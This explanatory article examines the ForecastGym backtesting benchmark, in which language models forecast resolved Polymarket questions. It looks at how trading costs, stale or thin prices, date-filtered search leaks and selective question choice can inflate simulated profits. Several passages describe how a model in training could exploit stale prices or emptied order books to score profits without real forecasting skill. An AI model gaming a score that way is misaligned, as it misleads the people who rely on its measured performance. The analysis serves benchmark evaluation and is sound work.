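Trading costs could account for most of the losses from early sales, though Tao and colleagues attribute them to prices tending to move away from a model's forecasts when the two differ. Take a contract that stays at 50 cents with a 2-cent spread, about the median in Dubach's Polymarket data. A trader who buys it and later sells it pays half the spread and a fee each time, losing 10.8 cents per dollar, while one who holds it to settlement pays these costs once and loses 5.4 cents on average. Both figures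 are close to those in the table, so the models' trades may have roughly broken even before spreads and fees.

The intervals for trades held to settlement extend about 24 cents either side of the average, which is too wide to rule out a good profit or a heavy loss. Narrowing them to 5 cents either side would take roughly 3,300 questions of the same kind, compared with about 600 if the trader sells at the next state. ForecastGym has 144 questions with outcomes so far.

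### What a later price can reward

Selling at the next state makes the score less noisy, but it adds a second recorded price that can be wrong. The profit per contract, before costs, is then the later price minus the earlier one, whatever the outcome. Investors who traded on stale fund prices profited the same way, by redeeming at the next day's NAV.

Suppose a contract last traded at 40 cents, but traders now value it at 55. A forecaster that knows only the current value buys at the stale price and gains 15 cents when the next snapshot shows 55. If 55% is the right probability, holding to settlement also earns 15 cents on average, so a stale entry price inflates both scores.

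The difference is how quickly a program in training could find the pattern. Outcomes vary so much that an average gain of 15 cents would be two standard errors above zero only after about 44 independent trades. If trades are scored on price moves between snapshots, and those moves have a standard deviation of 10 cents, two trades would be enough.

Errors in the later price affect only the score based on early sales. Suppose a contract is correctly priced at 10 cents, and by the next snapshot most traders have withdrawn their orders, leaving a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 99. The midpoint is 50 cents, so with the 10-cent cap the simulation lets the trader sell at 40. A real seller would get 1 cent. A model that learned when order books tend to empty could earn this profit repeatedly without any information about the event. Holding the same contracts to settlement would earn nothing on average.

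Early sales can also leave a good forecast unrewarded. If the model is right but traders take a week to agree, selling after two days earns nothing and still costs two fees. Tao and colleagues report results for both early sales and settlement, which is a useful check because a model that profits only from early sales may be predicting recorded prices rather than events.

### When the price and the evidence don't match

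ForecastGym uses the latest market price at or before the time of each state, so the price is never newer than the evidence, but in a quiet market it can be hours older. In the first section's merger example, where a ruling makes the event 98% likely and the recorded price is still 40 cents, a $1 purchase with a 2-cent spread has an expected profit of $1.35. That would cover the costs of about 25 ordinary trades held to settlement. The spread and fee rules barely reduce such a profit, and the price floor doesn't apply.

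A price newer than the evidence would hide a model's skill, as in the first section. A model that could see the price could also infer news from it, for example by noticing a jump from 40 to 98 cents. Copying the new price would improve the model's Brier score, but it couldn't make money by buying at that price. It could, however, profit from a related contract whose recorded price was still old. ForecastGym avoids most of this risk by including at most one question per event.

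Giving Gemini the quotes roughly halved the gap between its forecasts and the market's. This improved its Brier score by 0.018, but the score was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

### Searching again after the outcome

To test whether the searches needed to be saved, Tao and colleagues reran some of them after the questions had settled. They reran two queries for the last state of each of 60 questions, with and without the search service's date filter. They then used a language model with access to the outcomes to look for later information in the results.

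| Search results | Outcome all but stated, no filter | Outcome all but stated, date filter | Gemini's Brier score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% of questions | 92% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | no usable filter | not tested |

Gemini scored 0.224 on the same questions when given the Tavily results saved while the questions were open. The judge also flagged 10% of those questions, mostly because the deciding fact was already public or the judge made a mistake.

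Exa's filter removed every page with a known date after the cutoff but let through pages with no known date, which made up 61% of its results. Even a correctly dated page can contain newer information, since a website may publish a preview of a game and later replace it with the final score without changing the page's date.

A few leaks can make a useless forecaster look profitable. If a leak makes the model 99% sure of the right side of a 50-cent contract, the trade earns about 91 cents per dollar after costs. The other trades lose 5.4 cents on average, so leaks on one trade in 18 would be enough to cover their losses.

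In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger set of questions. They ran date-limited searches for about 390 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On Google, searches for 71% of the questions returned at least one page with a major hint from after the cutoff, and searches for 41% returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

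Leaks had causes other than updated pages. For a question about North Korean missile launches, a 2016 article contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. In another case, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that there hadn't been one. Later information appeared in about 46% of Google results for 2021 cutoffs and 27% for 2025 cutoffs, so a training set of old prices is more exposed to leaks than a recent one.

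El Lahib and colleagues also found that one model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with only the strongly leaking ones. This difference overstates the typical effect, because they chose questions with at least one page that gave the answer, and showed the model the leaking pages without the clean ones. In ForecastGym's test, the model read whatever the filtered search returned, so the fall from 0.224 to 0.080 is better evidence of how wrong an ordinary backtest with Exa would be. But 44 of the 60 questions in that test were about sports and culture, and pages with final scores are easy to find.

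Search results can still reveal later events after the leaking pages are deleted. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff in December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. The pages may have been old, but the search engine's ranking probably reflected later events. ForecastGym saves the results that each service returned at the time, so later events can't affect which results appear.

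Official statistics can also leak later information. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) re-examined an AI system that appeared to beat the standard forecasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations. Nearly all of its advantage came from using figures that officials had revised after the forecast date. A simulated trade on an inflation or employment contract would have the same fault if it used today's version of last year's data.

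A trading score needs cleaner evidence than a ranking of models does, because it compares a model with the market. Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* argues that a leak shared by every model leaves the comparison between them fair but distorts the comparison with the market. FutureSearch reports that its tests on frozen web pages rank systems in much the same order as live questions do. But a shared leak could still favour the models that are best at finding the answer in the pages.

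### Hindcast's archive and its choice of markets

In *Hindcast* (2026), by Ye, Dineen and colleagues, a model forecasts resolved Polymarket questions by searching an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments instead of the live web. The search returns only items written before a cutoff, and the market price is the one recorded at that cutoff. Because the archive never changes, later edits can't leak the outcome.

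Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models by 0.02 to 0.08. In ForecastGym, the saved search results improved the four main models' scores by 0.04 to 0.08. Both gains are well below the 0.144 that Gemini gained from Exa's leaks. More reading can also make forecasts worse. On questions about which song would top the Billboard chart, the models often treated fans' excitement on Reddit as evidence and abandoned a correct forecast of No.

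Hindcast's way of choosing markets would create false profits in simulated trades, even with its matched prices. In the original pool, 83% of the markets resolved No, but Hindcast selects 106 that resolved Yes and 110 that resolved No. If prices in the pool were accurate, contracts at 20 cents would pay out 20% of the time. If the selection also took no account of price, about 54% of the 20-cent contracts in the final set would pay out, and buying all of them would earn an average of about 34 cents per contract.

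A second selection step has a similar effect. A language model that knew the outcomes kept only markets where Reddit strongly supported the side that won. If 100 contracts cost 50 cents each and the discussion favors the right side in 60 of them, following it earns an average of 10 cents a contract. Dropping the 40 misleading cases raises that to 50 cents. Hindcast's main purpose was to compare a model with and without the archive, and neither step matters much for that, though the second probably makes the archive look more helpful than it is.

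*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayed Polymarket questions meant for training and testing, also drops questions with too little evidence. It requires enough evidence for an informed forecast, but that evidence doesn't have to favor the side that won. This rule is safer, provided that whoever applies it doesn't look at the outcome.

### A review score above 90

One ForecastGym question was whether a Metascore, the average review score on Metacritic, would rise above 90. Scores above that level appeared online the day after release. The models raised their forecasts sharply at their next state, while the market stayed below 50%. The question resolved Yes.

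If sellers were still offering Yes below 50 cents after the scores appeared, the opportunity was real. For example, with a midpoint of 45 cents, a 4-cent spread and a true probability of 90%, a $1 purchase would earn about 88 cents on average. A faster trader might have taken the offers first, but a model that read the scores and bought what was left would have earned the money fairly.

The profit is an artefact if the recorded price came from a trade before the scores appeared or was the midpoint of a nearly empty book. The time of the last trade and the quotes at the moment of the search would show whether either was the case. Even a real offer might have covered only a few contracts, which a $1 stake is too small to reveal.

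The traders may also have had a good reason to hesitate. A Metascore can fall as more reviews come in, so a score above 90 on the first day may not last until the day that decides the question. The price could therefore have been reasonable and the Yes result partly luck. Testing this would require many similar questions, and Tao and colleagues picked this one because it had the largest update toward the outcome.

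In other large disagreements, the market was right. One question asked whether an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of at most 46,000, but the market put the probability at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. Another question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three models had read about these limits and still gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%.

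Slow or thinly traded prices may be more common early in a market's life. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close. Just after opening, four models had lower (better) Brier scores than the market, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 17% lower. Just before the close, all ten did worse than the market, and Claude's score was 83% higher. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices reflect fewer traders, which would also mean fewer contracts to buy. They relied on date-filtered search, so leaks of later information may explain part of the models' early advantage.

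### Behind the market, but level with the best people

None of ForecastGym's models was more accurate than the market. At the last state, the four main models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244, compared with 0.176 for the market. Averaging their forecasts didn't help, and even a blend that gave the market 80% of the weight scored slightly worse than the market alone. The models almost matched the market on standard sports bets, so nearly all of the gap came from other questions.

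AI forecasters have nonetheless done well against people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the contest as evidence that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

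Those contests compare AI systems with individual people or small teams, while a market price combines the views of many traders with money at stake. Many of the leading AI forecasters are also specialised systems, which Alexander estimates are about six months ahead of general models like those in ForecastGym. The ForecastGym models also had to work from someone else's searches.

Better searches might have narrowed the models' gap to the market. Tao and colleagues examined the states where the models trailed the market most, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models hadn't seen as to information they had misread. This attribution is uncertain because Gemini made it with access to the outcomes, and important facts are easier to recognise in hindsight. But the choice of search service clearly mattered. Switching services changed Gemini's Brier score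 by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 difference between the best and worst of the four main models.
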